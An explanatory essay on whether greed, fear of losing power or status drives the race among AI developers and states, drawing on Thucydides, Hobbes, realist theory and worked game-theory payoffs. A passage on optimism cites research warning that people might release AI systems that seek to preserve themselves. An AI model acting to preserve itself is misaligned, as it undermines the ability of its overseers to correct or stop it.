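# Greed, fear or status: what drives the pursuit of power in technology races, and whether AI development can be slowed by cooperation

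## What greed, fear and status mean in a race

In a technology race, each side develops a technology faster and less safely because rivals might get it first. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in one now. Several of their leaders say publicly that the race is dangerous, but they continue to compete, and observers disagree about why. Some blame greed, some the fear of losing power to a rival, and some the wish to rank first. Others hold that competition produces races whatever the competitors want. The motive matters in practice because a promise of restraint that would calm a frightened competitor may look like an opportunity to a greedy one.

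On 30 November 2026, the leaders of three top AI developers called for limits on their own industry within hours of one another (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, suggested giving the US government authority to block training or releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may surpass people.

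Altman and Brockman also wrote that it is imperative to continue building smarter AI. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed the first training stage of a new model by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei considered that delay very substantial because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had listed its shares in the biggest initial offering in history. Umoh observed more generally in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the industry's leaders admit the technology could be catastrophic while they race to make it more powerful.

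Critics and insiders read this conduct differently. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, saw the request for limits as itself self-interested. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which VandeHei and Allen explain as rules that giants can afford to follow but start-ups can't. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July gave an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be greedy: each company, and each country, is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

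### Fear, honour and interest

The idea that greed, fear and status drive the pursuit of power is old. In Thucydides' *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War (432 B.C.)*, Athenian envoys explain to the Spartan assembly how Athens came to rule an empire. They say Athens took command of the Greek alliance when Sparta would not continue the war against Persia, and that its main motive was fear, with honour and self-interest coming in afterwards. Later, some allies revolted and almost all of them came to hate Athens. It then seemed "no longer safe to give up our empire", especially as every city that left would go over to Sparta.

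The Athenian envoys were defending their city, and they had reason to stress fear because it is the most excusable of the three motives. Sparta's ally Corinth had just given the assembly a much less flattering account of the same conduct. The Corinthians said that Athenians count a plan they haven't carried out as a loss, have little time to enjoy what they own because they are always getting more, and by nature give no rest to anybody. The facts of the expansion fitted both Athens's explanation, fear, and its rivals' explanation, greed. Much of the argument about AI companies is similar, with the companies citing fear and their critics seeing greed.

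The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes arrived at nearly the same list in 1651, from an argument about people in general. Chapter 13 of his *Leviathan* names competition, diffidence and glory as the three principal causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (an old word for distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation, sometimes over something as small as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

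In modern terms, *greed* is wanting more wealth or power than one's own security requires. It covers the Athenians' self-interest and Hobbes's competition. By competition, Hobbes meant a motive, the desire for something that another person also wants. The modern claim that competition drives races whatever the motives is about the competitors' situation and needs separate treatment. *Fear of losing power* is wanting more power to avoid being overtaken, dominated or replaced by a rival. The *status motive*, which the Athenians called honour and Hobbes called glory, is wanting to rank above others, or to be recognised as first, for its own sake.

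### Power as an end and power as a means

Hobbes describes two kinds of people who end up seeking power. Some enjoy contemplating their own power and pursue conquest "farther than their security requires". Others would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds", but they expand too, because they can't survive for long on defence alone while the conquerors are around. Hobbes concludes that insecurity makes the pursuit of power endless, even for people who take no pleasure in it.

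A security-seeker wants power only to be safe, while a greedy actor would expand even if it were already safe. One could tell them apart by making both secure and seeing which one stops expanding. But rivals in a race are rarely secure, so a greedy actor can claim to be acting out of fear for a long time before any evidence contradicts it.

People can also seek power for reasons other than safety. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives the hope of curing most major diseases as a main reason for building AI. Someone who wants to lead in AI for that purpose wants more power than security requires, and so is greedy in the sense defined above, which implies no blame. But that person ought to be content if a rival finds the cures first, whereas a status-seeker would not be, because only one competitor can be first.

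### Two fears that pull in opposite directions

"Fear" in a race can mean two things with opposite effects. Fear of losing power speeds the race up, while *fear of catastrophe*, meaning fear of what the technology itself may do, favours slowing down. Similarly, Hobbes writes that distrust of others leads people to strike first, but he puts fear of death first in his list of the passions that incline them to peace.

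One person can hold both fears. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, and in the same paragraph wants the industry to slow down enough to get through safely. The two positions are consistent, but they show that we can't tell whether an AI developer's alarm is a reason to speed up or to slow down until we know what the developer fears.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a small calculation to show how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of losing control. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. That would end in either loss of control or a decisive Chinese military advantage, which the United States considers equally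 bad. It therefore builds, aware of the danger to humanity, because 10% is the lower risk. With the same values, it would hold back if it put its own chance of losing control above 20%.

The result depends heavily on treating domination by a rival as no better than extinction. Katzke and Futerman mention the physicist Arthur Compton, who took the opposite view when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending mankind. A state that cared only about extinction would count just the part of the 20% in which China loses control, and would hold back unless that part came to more than half.

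### Whose motive?

People, companies and states can join the same race for different reasons. OpenAI looks at AI through three "lenses": commercial (competition between firms), national (the security of countries) and human (a shared interest in developing superintelligence responsibly). A founder may race to be first, shareholders may back the race for a return, and a government may support it to avoid depending on a rival's systems.

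These motives can also conflict. VandeHei and Allen cite Axios reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees fear catastrophe, but their firms continue to train new models. Anyone who claims that greed drives the AI race therefore has to say whose greed, and show that this person or body makes the decisions that set the pace.

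### Four payoffs and two incentives

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way to work out what the motives imply. In this example, two developers each choose once between racing and holding back. Each has four possible payoffs: T ("temptation") for racing while the rival holds back, R ("reward") if both hold back, P ("punishment") if both race, and S ("sucker") for holding back while the rival races. The numbers here are invented.

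| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Race** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The *greed incentive* is T − R, what a developer gains by racing while the other holds back. Here it is 5 − 3 = 2. The *fear incentive* is P − S, the loss a developer avoids by racing when the other races too. Here it is 1 − 0 = 1.

These names can mislead, because an incentive is a difference between two numbers in a table, not a feeling or a character trait. A developer may value T highly because it loves money, or because it distrusts its rival and thinks winning would put it permanently out of the rival's reach. The greed incentive is equally large in both cases, even though the second developer is frightened. Similarly, a company that cares only about profit has a fear incentive if it would lose customers by holding back.

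In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economists Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) use the more neutral terms "temptation" and "risk" for the two comparisons. They report that earlier experimenters used "greed" and "fear" for the same differences divided by T − S, which in the example gives 0.4 and 0.2. They stress that the payoffs in their experiments are sums of money, and they make no claim about what else players might value. Players who cared only about money would always defect in these games, whatever the size of the two differences. The size of an incentive can affect behaviour only because people weigh money against other things, and laboratory experiments are needed to find out how they do so.

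For working out what a developer should do, it is simpler to let the payoffs include everything the developer cares about. Motives then enter earlier, by shaping the table. Suppose, for instance, that any racing at all brings a danger that falls on everyone. Fear of catastrophe then lowers T, P and S by the same amount and leaves R alone. The greed incentive shrinks and the fear incentive stays as it was. (If two racers are more dangerous than one, P falls further and the fear incentive shrinks as well.)

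### One example, three games

Let p be the chance, as one developer sees it, that the other will hold back. The expected advantage of racing over holding back is then

p × (T − R) + (1 − p) × (P − S).

With the payoffs in the table, this comes to 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, which is positive for every possible p, so racing is best whatever a developer expects the other to do. Each developer races and gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A game like this, in which both incentives are positive, is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

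Suppose T is 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a victory won by cutting corners on safety is worth little to the winner. The greed incentive becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the fear incentive is still 1. The advantage of racing is now 1 − 2p, so restraint is the better choice when the chance that the other side holds back is above 1/2, and the two choices are equally good at exactly 1/2. With only the fear incentive left, this is a *trust game*, also called a stag hunt or assurance game. Joint restraint is stable because neither side gains by being the only one to race, but joint racing is also stable because neither side gains by being the only one to hold back.

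In the third game, T is 5 again and S rises from 0 to 2, so being left behind is now bearable, perhaps because a laggard can easily copy the leader. The greed incentive is 2 again and the fear incentive is 1 − 2 = −1. Racing has an advantage of 3p − 1, so restraint is better only if the chance that the other side holds back is below 1/3. This is *chicken*, in which each side races if it expects the other to give way. In its stable outcomes, one side races and the other holds back.

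| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed incentive | Fear incentive | Restraint pays if the chance that the other holds back is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | (never pays) |
| Trust game | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | at least 1/2 |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | at most 1/3 |

More trust that a rival will hold back therefore gives a developer more reason to hold back in the trust game, where only the fear incentive is at work, but more reason to race in chicken, where only the greed incentive is. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust cannot change the choice. With these numbers it makes racing slightly more attractive, since the advantage of racing rises from 1 when the rival is certain to race to 2 when the rival is certain to hold back. Restraint would become worthwhile there only if the payoffs changed.

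The thresholds depend strongly on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust game, illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 1 for joint racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back while the other side races. (Their printed table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile once the chance that the other side holds back reaches 1/9, so it requires little trust. But their model also assumes that states are security-seekers, which care above all about survival and do not race for expansion or hegemony. A state that valued supremacy for its own sake could prefer racing alone (T) to joint restraint (R), and it would then not be playing a trust game.

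Status can make cooperation harder even in the trust game. If each developer gains one extra point for finishing ahead and loses one for finishing behind, T becomes 3 and S becomes −1, which raises the greed incentive to zero and the fear incentive to 2. Holding back is then as good as racing only if the other developer is certain to hold back too.

At a conference in November 2026, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach to building AI was safe. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, he answered that he did not know, and that Anthropic probably did not know what OpenAI was doing either. He called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing. He is right if the race is a trust game, since a developer willing to hold back may race merely because it cannot tell that its rival is willing too. If the race is a game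 of chicken, the uncertainty might do some good, because a developer that felt sure of its rival's caution would race.

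## The case that greed drives the race

People who blame greed for the race think that some people, companies and states want more wealth or power than they need to be safe, and would keep racing even against a rival that posed no threat. A developer that races only because it can't see what its rivals are doing would slow down once it saw them slow down, but people who blame greed doubt that the leading developers would.

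### An appetite without a limit

The Greeks called this appetite *pleonexia*, or wanting more than one's share. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon presents the view that everyone pursues it by nature and that only the law makes people settle for an equal share. Socrates later traces war to a similar source. A city that wants luxuries as well as necessities runs short of land and takes some from its neighbours, who will do the same if they too want unlimited wealth.

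In Book II of his *Politics*, Aristotle replied to Phaleas, a reformer who hoped to prevent crime by giving citizens equal property. Aristotle thought this would stop only petty crimes. People may steal because they are hungry or cold, he argued, but they commit the greatest crimes because they want more than they need: "Men do not become tyrants in order that they may not suffer cold." He considered greed insatiable. A payment of two obols (a small sum) had once been enough, he wrote, but when it became customary, people wanted more.

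Bertrand Russell made a similar point in *Power* (1938) about the Persian king Xerxes, who didn't lack food, clothes or wives when he set out to conquer Athens. Russell also thought that the love of power varies widely between people, and that where positions of power are open to all, the people who love power most tend to get them. If he was right, the greed view only has to be true of those who come to lead companies and states, not of people in general.

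Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, which explains world politics mainly by power, gave the most extreme version. In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), he argued that people can satisfy their vital needs, but that the desire for power would end only when there was nobody left to dominate. (He described it as a desire about one's position among other people, so it overlaps with the status motive.)

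These observations show that people seek more power than comfort requires, but not that greed is the reason. A tyrant who is warm and well fed may still fear the next tyrant. Hobbes's modest people, who expand because they can't survive on defence alone, would also look insatiable to an outsider. Better evidence would come from actors who expanded when they were already fairly safe.

### States that want more

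In his influential *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states care first about maintaining their positions. Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), objected that this is true only of states that are satisfied with what they have. He argued that contemporary realists had left out the states that want more, which earlier realists such as Morgenthau had treated as a separate type. Rynning and Ringsmose, in *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?*, similarly argue that modern realists tend to assume either that all states are satisfied or that all of them want to change the existing order.

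Part of Schweller's argument is that Stephen Walt's study of alliances used too narrow a sample. Walt found that states usually join together against a threatening power and rarely side with it, but he looked only at states that faced a significant external threat. His sample therefore can't show what states do when nothing threatens them. Schweller points to states that joined a stronger side for the spoils. In his reading, safety from Germany was not Italy's main reason for declaring war on France in 1940, and Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 more for unearned gains than for security. He concludes that states choose allies "by appetite as well as fear".

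These cases are better evidence than Aristotle's tyrants, although they depend on Schweller's reading of the leaders' reasons. The sampling problem also affects arguments about AI. A greedy company with a close rival has good reason to fear that rival, so anyone who studies only close competitors will find plenty of fear. The conduct of a company with a long, secure lead would be more informative.

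In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Schweller went further and asked why states that want only security would feel threatened if every other state wanted the same. States have reason to fear each other only if some want more than security or are suspected of wanting more. Because suspicion alone may be enough, the argument doesn't establish that greedy states are common.

This report takes the term "greed" from Charles Glaser, another political scientist. His *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992) distinguishes greedy states from "not-greedy" ones, which want to expand only where their security requires it. He avoided the usual word "expansionist" because frightened states may expand too. In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, he later argued that a state's motives, military means and information about its adversary should determine its strategy.

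A state can be both greedy and insecure, and Glaser criticises older models for overlooking such states. Napoleon may have been both. Schweller quotes him as saying that conquest had made him what he was and that "only conquest can enable me to hold my position". Glaser describes two ways greed can lead to exaggerated fear. A state may excuse its greedy actions as self-defence and come to believe the excuse. It may also fail to see that its own greed provoked the alliance that now opposes it. An AI company could make the same mistakes, so its alarm about rivals might be sincere even if it began with greed.

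### What the first company wins and who pays

The commercial form of the argument assumes only that the first company wins a very large prize and that the risk falls mostly on other people, so it holds even if companies' greed has limits. Suppose the first company to build some AI system gains 10, in any unit, and the others get nothing. Racing adds 0.3 to a company's chance of winning and 0.05 to the chance of a disaster in which it would lose 20. The company's expected gain from racing is therefore 0.3 × 10 = 3 and its expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1, for a net expected gain of 2.

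Suppose everyone else would also lose 1,000 in the disaster. Their expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which the company leaves out of its calculation. The company would keep racing unless its own loss in a disaster exceeded 60, however much other people stood to lose. Racing might also bring other people benefits sooner, such as the cures Amodei hopes for, but those would have to be worth 50 in expectation to make up for the risk.

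The result also depends on how much more the winner earns than the runner-up. If the runner-up earned 8, winning would be worth only 2 more than losing. Racing would then bring in 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, less than its expected cost of 1, so a company that cared only about profit would hold back. Greed therefore explains a race better when the winner can keep its lead, for instance by using its system to build the next one faster, than when rivals can sell something nearly as good a few months later.

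Two such companies now compete for the prize of 10, and the loser gets nothing. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning, worth 5, and they add no danger. If one races alone, its chance rises to 0.8 and its rival's falls to 0.2. If both race, each again has a 0.5 chance, but together they add 0.1 to the chance of disaster. Each company loses 20 in a disaster, whoever causes it. One company's expected payoffs are as follows.

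| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | R = 5 | S = 2 − 1 = 1 |
| **Race** | T = 8 − 1 = 7 | P = 5 − 2 = 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with a greed incentive of 2 and a fear incentive of 2, even though both companies want only money. Both race and get 3 each, and the rest of the world has an expected loss of 100. If both held back, they would get 5 each.

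### Why a greedy actor would risk its own ruin

States have taken gambles that could destroy them. Greed seems a poor explanation for such gambles, because a state that is destroyed can't enjoy what it wins. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, gives the examples of Germany under the Kaiser and again under Hitler, and of Imperial Japan. Each began a war that destroyed it. If those states wanted more than security required, they lost what they already had by pursuing it.

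Part of the answer is that the people who decide may bear little of the loss. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, and an executive may keep years of pay after a company collapses. This explanation is weaker for a disaster that kills everyone, including the racer. With the chances in the example, racing is worthwhile only if the disaster is less than six times as bad for the racer as the prize is good (0.3 divided by 0.05). A founder who is already rich would have to value a further fortune at more than a sixth of everything he would lose by dying. That seems unlikely if the fortune is only money, but perhaps less unlikely if he expects AI to give him enormous power or a much longer life.

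Optimism can explain why racers race in cases that shared losses can't explain. Suppose a racer would gain 3 by racing but add a 0.05 chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100. If it estimated that chance correctly, it would expect to lose 5 and would hold back, but if it put the chance at 0.02, it would expect to lose only 2 and would race. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of why great powers overexpand, finds that statesmen have exaggerated the benefits and likely success of expansion and underrated its costs. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect that some people might deliberately release AI systems that seek to preserve themselves. They write that these people may not understand how large the risk is, or may accept it on "their own personal calculus".

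Experience doesn't necessarily correct such optimism. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that states can survive under many different policies, and that realists explain reckless aggression badly because they assume that states pursue security. Of those who took a 5% risk of ruin ten times, about 60% would come through unharmed, and they might well conclude that the gamble had been safe.

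However, optimism doesn't favour greed over fear as an explanation. Snyder says that the same reasoning made war seem unavoidable "even for states motivated primarily by the desire for security", so frightened actors misjudge risks too. AI leaders also publicly admit that the technology could be catastrophic, so their optimism would have to be about something narrower, such as their own company's ability to manage a danger that they expect others to mishandle.

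### How greed can favour a slowdown

In the example above, two purely greedy companies would prefer joint restraint to a race, because each would get 5 instead of 3. Economists call an agreement among competitors to limit supply and raise their profits a cartel. Oil producers limit the number of barrels. AI developers could limit how often they train a new model, which would save money and let them sell each model for longer. Their customers would wait longer for better systems and might pay more for existing ones. Unlike an oil cartel, this one would also spare the public an expected loss of 100.

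Cartels are hard to keep together. Each member gains 2 by racing in secret while the other holds back, so the members need a way to detect cheating and respond to it. Newcomers can also break up a cartel. Suppose that while the two companies hold back, a third starts racing and has a 0.4 chance of winning the prize. Each of the original two is left with a 0.3 chance, worth 3, and bears an expected loss of 1 from the newcomer's racing, so the slowdown is now worth 2 to each. If the newcomer would have no chance against two companies racing at full speed, the original two would do better to go back to racing, which is worth 3 to each.

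Greedy leaders therefore have a reason to ask the government for binding rules. A government can punish a member that cheats and keep newcomers out, for example by requiring a licence that only a large company can afford. David Sacks alleged such a motive when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

The companies may also disagree about when to stop. Suppose a freeze would leave the leader with a 0.7 chance of the prize and its rival with 0.3, while in a race the rival would catch up and each would have a 0.5 chance. The freeze is worth 7 to the leader and 3 to the rival. The race is worth only 3 to each because of its added danger, so the leader gains 4 from the freeze and the rival gains nothing. A greedy competitor would therefore ask for restraint when it is ahead and resist it when it is behind. Karpf's observation that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow fits this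 pattern.

A company's support for a slowdown is thus weak evidence either way about whether it is greedy. A company that fears catastrophe would also want the rules to bind rivals and newcomers, because in the example a newcomer's racing adds the same 0.05 to the chance of disaster as anyone else's. The terms that a company will accept are more informative. A greedy leader would oppose a slowdown that let rivals catch up or limited what it could earn. A leader that feared catastrophe above all would accept those terms if they made disaster less likely.

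### What greed predicts about agreements

If greed drives the race, reassurance will fail. The two-company example is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust can't change either company's choice, and in a game of chicken trust would make matters worse. If a rival opened its laboratories to inspectors and showed that it was not about to overtake, a frightened company might slow down, but a greedy one would still have no reason to.

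Glaser (2024), in *Fear factor*, says the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it. This advice fits what political scientists call the deterrence model, which assumes that the adversary already knows it has nothing to fear, shares few interests with its opponent and reads concessions as weakness. During the Cold War, as Glaser recalled in GW Research (2011), American "hawks" saw the Soviet Union as a greedy state and wanted to compete with it. "Doves" thought insecurity drove Soviet policy and wanted to reduce Soviet fears through cooperation.

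A greedy actor can still respond to costs. Aristotle tells how the Persian governor Autophradates was about to besiege Atarneus when its ruler, Eubulus, told him to work out how long the siege would take and what it would cost. Eubulus offered to leave the city at once for a smaller sum. Autophradates thought about it and gave up the siege. Eubulus had persuaded him that conquest was a bad bargain without doing anything to make him feel safer.

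By the same reasoning, greedy developers would keep an agreement to slow down only while they gained more from restraint than from cheating, or while somebody punished cheating heavily enough. In the example, the expected punishment would have to exceed 2. If inspectors caught only one cheat in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8.

Developers that are both greedy and insecure are harder to hold to an agreement, because a threat to punish cheating may also make them feel less safe. To comply, they would need to expect punishment if they raced and believe that nobody would take advantage of them if they held back.

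## The case that fear of losing power drives the race

People who think fear drives the race believe a developer content with its position may race as hard as a greedy one, because it can't keep that position without advancing. Hobbes made a similar argument about people in general in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*. He wrote that people have "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" all their lives, and that even those who would be content with moderate power may need more to protect what they have.

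Hobbes applied this even to kings, who have the most power and still work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. He didn't think fear explained everything, because he expected a king who had made himself safe to start wanting fame, ease or admiration instead. He also thought fear of oppression could lead people to look for allies as well as to strike first, so fear can be a reason to cooperate.

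### How one side's safety endangers another

The political scientist John Herz named the international version of this problem the *security dilemma* in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In Herz's account, groups with no authority above them worry that others will attack or dominate them, so each acquires power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. No group ever feels entirely safe, so all keep accumulating power, even if all they want is safety.

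Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that people in ordinary life can usually make themselves safer without endangering others. Someone can put bars on the windows, for example, without alarming the neighbors. But a navy strong enough to protect a country's own shipping can also cut off another country's trade. Similarly, an AI company that speeds up so that nobody can overtake it puts its rivals in more danger of falling behind.

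How far the competition goes depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose a developer that is worried about its position spends an extra 10 units of money on computing power. If each side needs to add only half of what the other has just added to feel as safe as before, the additions are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total approaches 20. If each side instead needs to add 20% more than the other has just added, the additions are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they stop only when one side runs out of money. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the result of such a spiral as more hostility, with neither side better off than before.

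Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited does most to drive the dilemma. In the payoff table, this is the fear of getting S, the payoff for holding back while the other side races. In the trust game with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, holding back is worthwhile if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. If being left behind would be ruinous (S = −8), that likelihood has to be at least 90%. If it would be only a small setback (S = 0.8), about 17% is enough.

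Actors that can survive being cheated also have time to see what others do before responding. An AI developer can risk waiting if it could catch up within a few months, but not if it expects the winner to shut it out permanently.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis used two variables to explain why the security dilemma is more severe in some situations than in others. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, as in the example where the additions shrink.

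The other variable is whether anyone can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Where purely defensive weapons such as forts are effective, security-seekers can protect themselves without alarming each other and can recognise each other by what they buy. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
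| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: security-seekers behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides can often be safe |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with some warning | Doubly stable |

AI probably belongs in the top row. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses a race between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of valuable task at least as well as people. Contributors Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often work in the same way. Inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell the two apart. A state that wants AI only for medicine and defence therefore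 has trouble proving it.

It is much less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, partly because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys. A nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race could then still deter an invasion, which would put it in much the same position as a state with strong defences. But Miles Brundage expects AI to make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop, which would help attackers.

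Nuclear weapons can't stop a company from losing its customers, so a company may have more to fear from losing the race than a nuclear-armed state does. Leaders can also act on mistaken fears. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike is technically impossible. In Jervis's account, European leaders made a comparable mistake before 1914 when they thought attack had the advantage, although trenches and machine guns favoured defence.

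### Promises that a stronger side won't keep

The security dilemma is worst when states are unsure what the others want, but *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes a reason for conflict that would remain even if each side understood the other's motives perfectly. Suppose a state knows that its rival is about to become stronger. The rival prefers peace and promises not to demand more than it has now. Once it is stronger, though, it can get more by demanding it, because the other state would probably lose a war and no higher authority will enforce the promise. This *commitment problem* may lead the declining state to attack early, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

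*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Suppose two states are dividing something that yields 1 every year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. The rising state would have a 40% chance of winning a war now and an 80% chance next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If it waits, the rising state can demand what it would then expect from a war, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year. That would leave the declining state with only 0.36, so it fights now if it cares enough about the future.

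Both states would prefer a permanent agreement that gave the declining state 0.55 and the rising state 0.45 to a war now. The rising state can expect only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from such a war, so it would sign. But the declining state knows that the rising state would have no reason to keep to 0.45 next year, when it could get 0.64.

In this example, an early war is worthwhile only if the rising state's chance of winning would otherwise grow by more than 25 percentage points. In general, if war destroys a share *d* of the prize, that chance must grow by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). A war that destroyed half the prize would never be worth starting for this reason, because the chance can't grow by more than 100 points.

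The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Powell's condition suggests that between nuclear-armed states, such a war depends on leaders believing they could avoid most of the destruction. Sabotage would destroy less than a war, so a smaller expected shift in power could trigger it.

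Powell finds the same logic in coups and civil wars, where people also accept losses to secure a share before power shifts. Racing could be another way to secure a share, and racers may think it wastes very little of the prize. If they expected it to waste only 2%, an expected shift in power of just over 2 percentage points would be enough to make them race. This assumes racing secures a share as reliably as winning a war does, which is doubtful, but it shows why a commitment problem could easily cause a race without causing a war.

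A developer close to superintelligence might sincerely promise to share the benefits and leave its rivals alone. But as Jervis says of states, today's leaders can't bind their successors, and by then the rivals might be too weak to enforce the promise. An agreement to slow down can raise the same problem if it changes who will be stronger afterwards. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. When Powell changes the model so that one concession can shift the balance sharply, bargaining can break down. Rivals might therefore accept a slowdown in small steps more easily than a single pause that could decide who wins.

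### Companies that fear being replaced

Companies can also fear for their position. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist might spend more on an invention than a newcomer would. Suppose a monopolist earns 10, and a new product will go to whoever pays most for it. If a newcomer gets the product, the two companies compete and earn 3 each. The newcomer would therefore pay up to 3 for the product, while the monopolist would pay up to 7 to avoid losing that much. The monopolist can outbid the newcomer by paying slightly more than 3, and this is worthwhile even if it never sells the product.

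The monopolist has more at stake because competition reduces the companies' total profit from 10 to 6. If the new product attracted enough customers for each company to earn 6, the monopolist would lose only 4 and the newcomer would outbid it. So when competition would destroy much of the profit, fear of being replaced gives a leader more reason to spend than its challenger has.

Kenneth Arrow had described an effect in the opposite direction, which economists call the *replacement effect*, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A monopolist that invents something better partly replaces its own profits. Suppose a better product costs 5 to develop and would earn 12 for a company with the whole market. A monopolist already earning 10 would gain only 2, so the product isn't worth developing. A newcomer with no existing profits would gain the full 12 and would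 go ahead.

The two arguments can both be true if the monopolist's behaviour depends on how close its rivals are. With no rival nearby, it compares 12 with 10 and does nothing. If a newcomer is about to take the whole market, it compares 12 with zero and has a strong reason to develop the product first. A leader driven by fear should therefore relax when its lead is long and secure, and speed up when a rival gets close.

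The monopolist in these examples wants only money but still has a fear incentive. A founder who cared more about controlling the company than about its profits might react even more strongly to the threat of being overtaken.

### Rulers who block a technology

Fear of losing power can also slow a technology down. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that some rulers have blocked inventions that would have made both their countries and themselves richer. New technology can weaken the advantages that keep a ruler in office, they argued, and a ruler who expects to be replaced gets little benefit from a richer country.

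Suppose holding power is worth 100 to a ruler, who has a 10% chance of being overthrown. A new technology would make power worth 110 but raise that chance to 30%, perhaps because it lets opponents organise. Without the technology, the ruler expects 0.9 × 100 = 90, and with it only 0.7 × 110 = 77, so the ruler blocks it.

If a foreign rival has adopted the technology and would have a 40% chance of conquering the country if it stayed backward, blocking the technology is worth only 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 to the ruler. Adopting it is still worth 77 if it removes the danger of conquest, so the ruler adopts it. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise find that foreign threats make blocking less likely. They also expect less blocking from rulers so entrenched that no technology threatens them, and from rulers who face so much political competition that they would lose office by falling behind.

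A ruler who fears losing power to a foreign rival thus has a reason to race, while one who fears challengers at home may have a reason to hold back. A government worried about its own AI companies becoming too powerful would have a reason to restrain them, but a weaker one if it thought another country was about to get ahead.

### Who is there to be afraid of?

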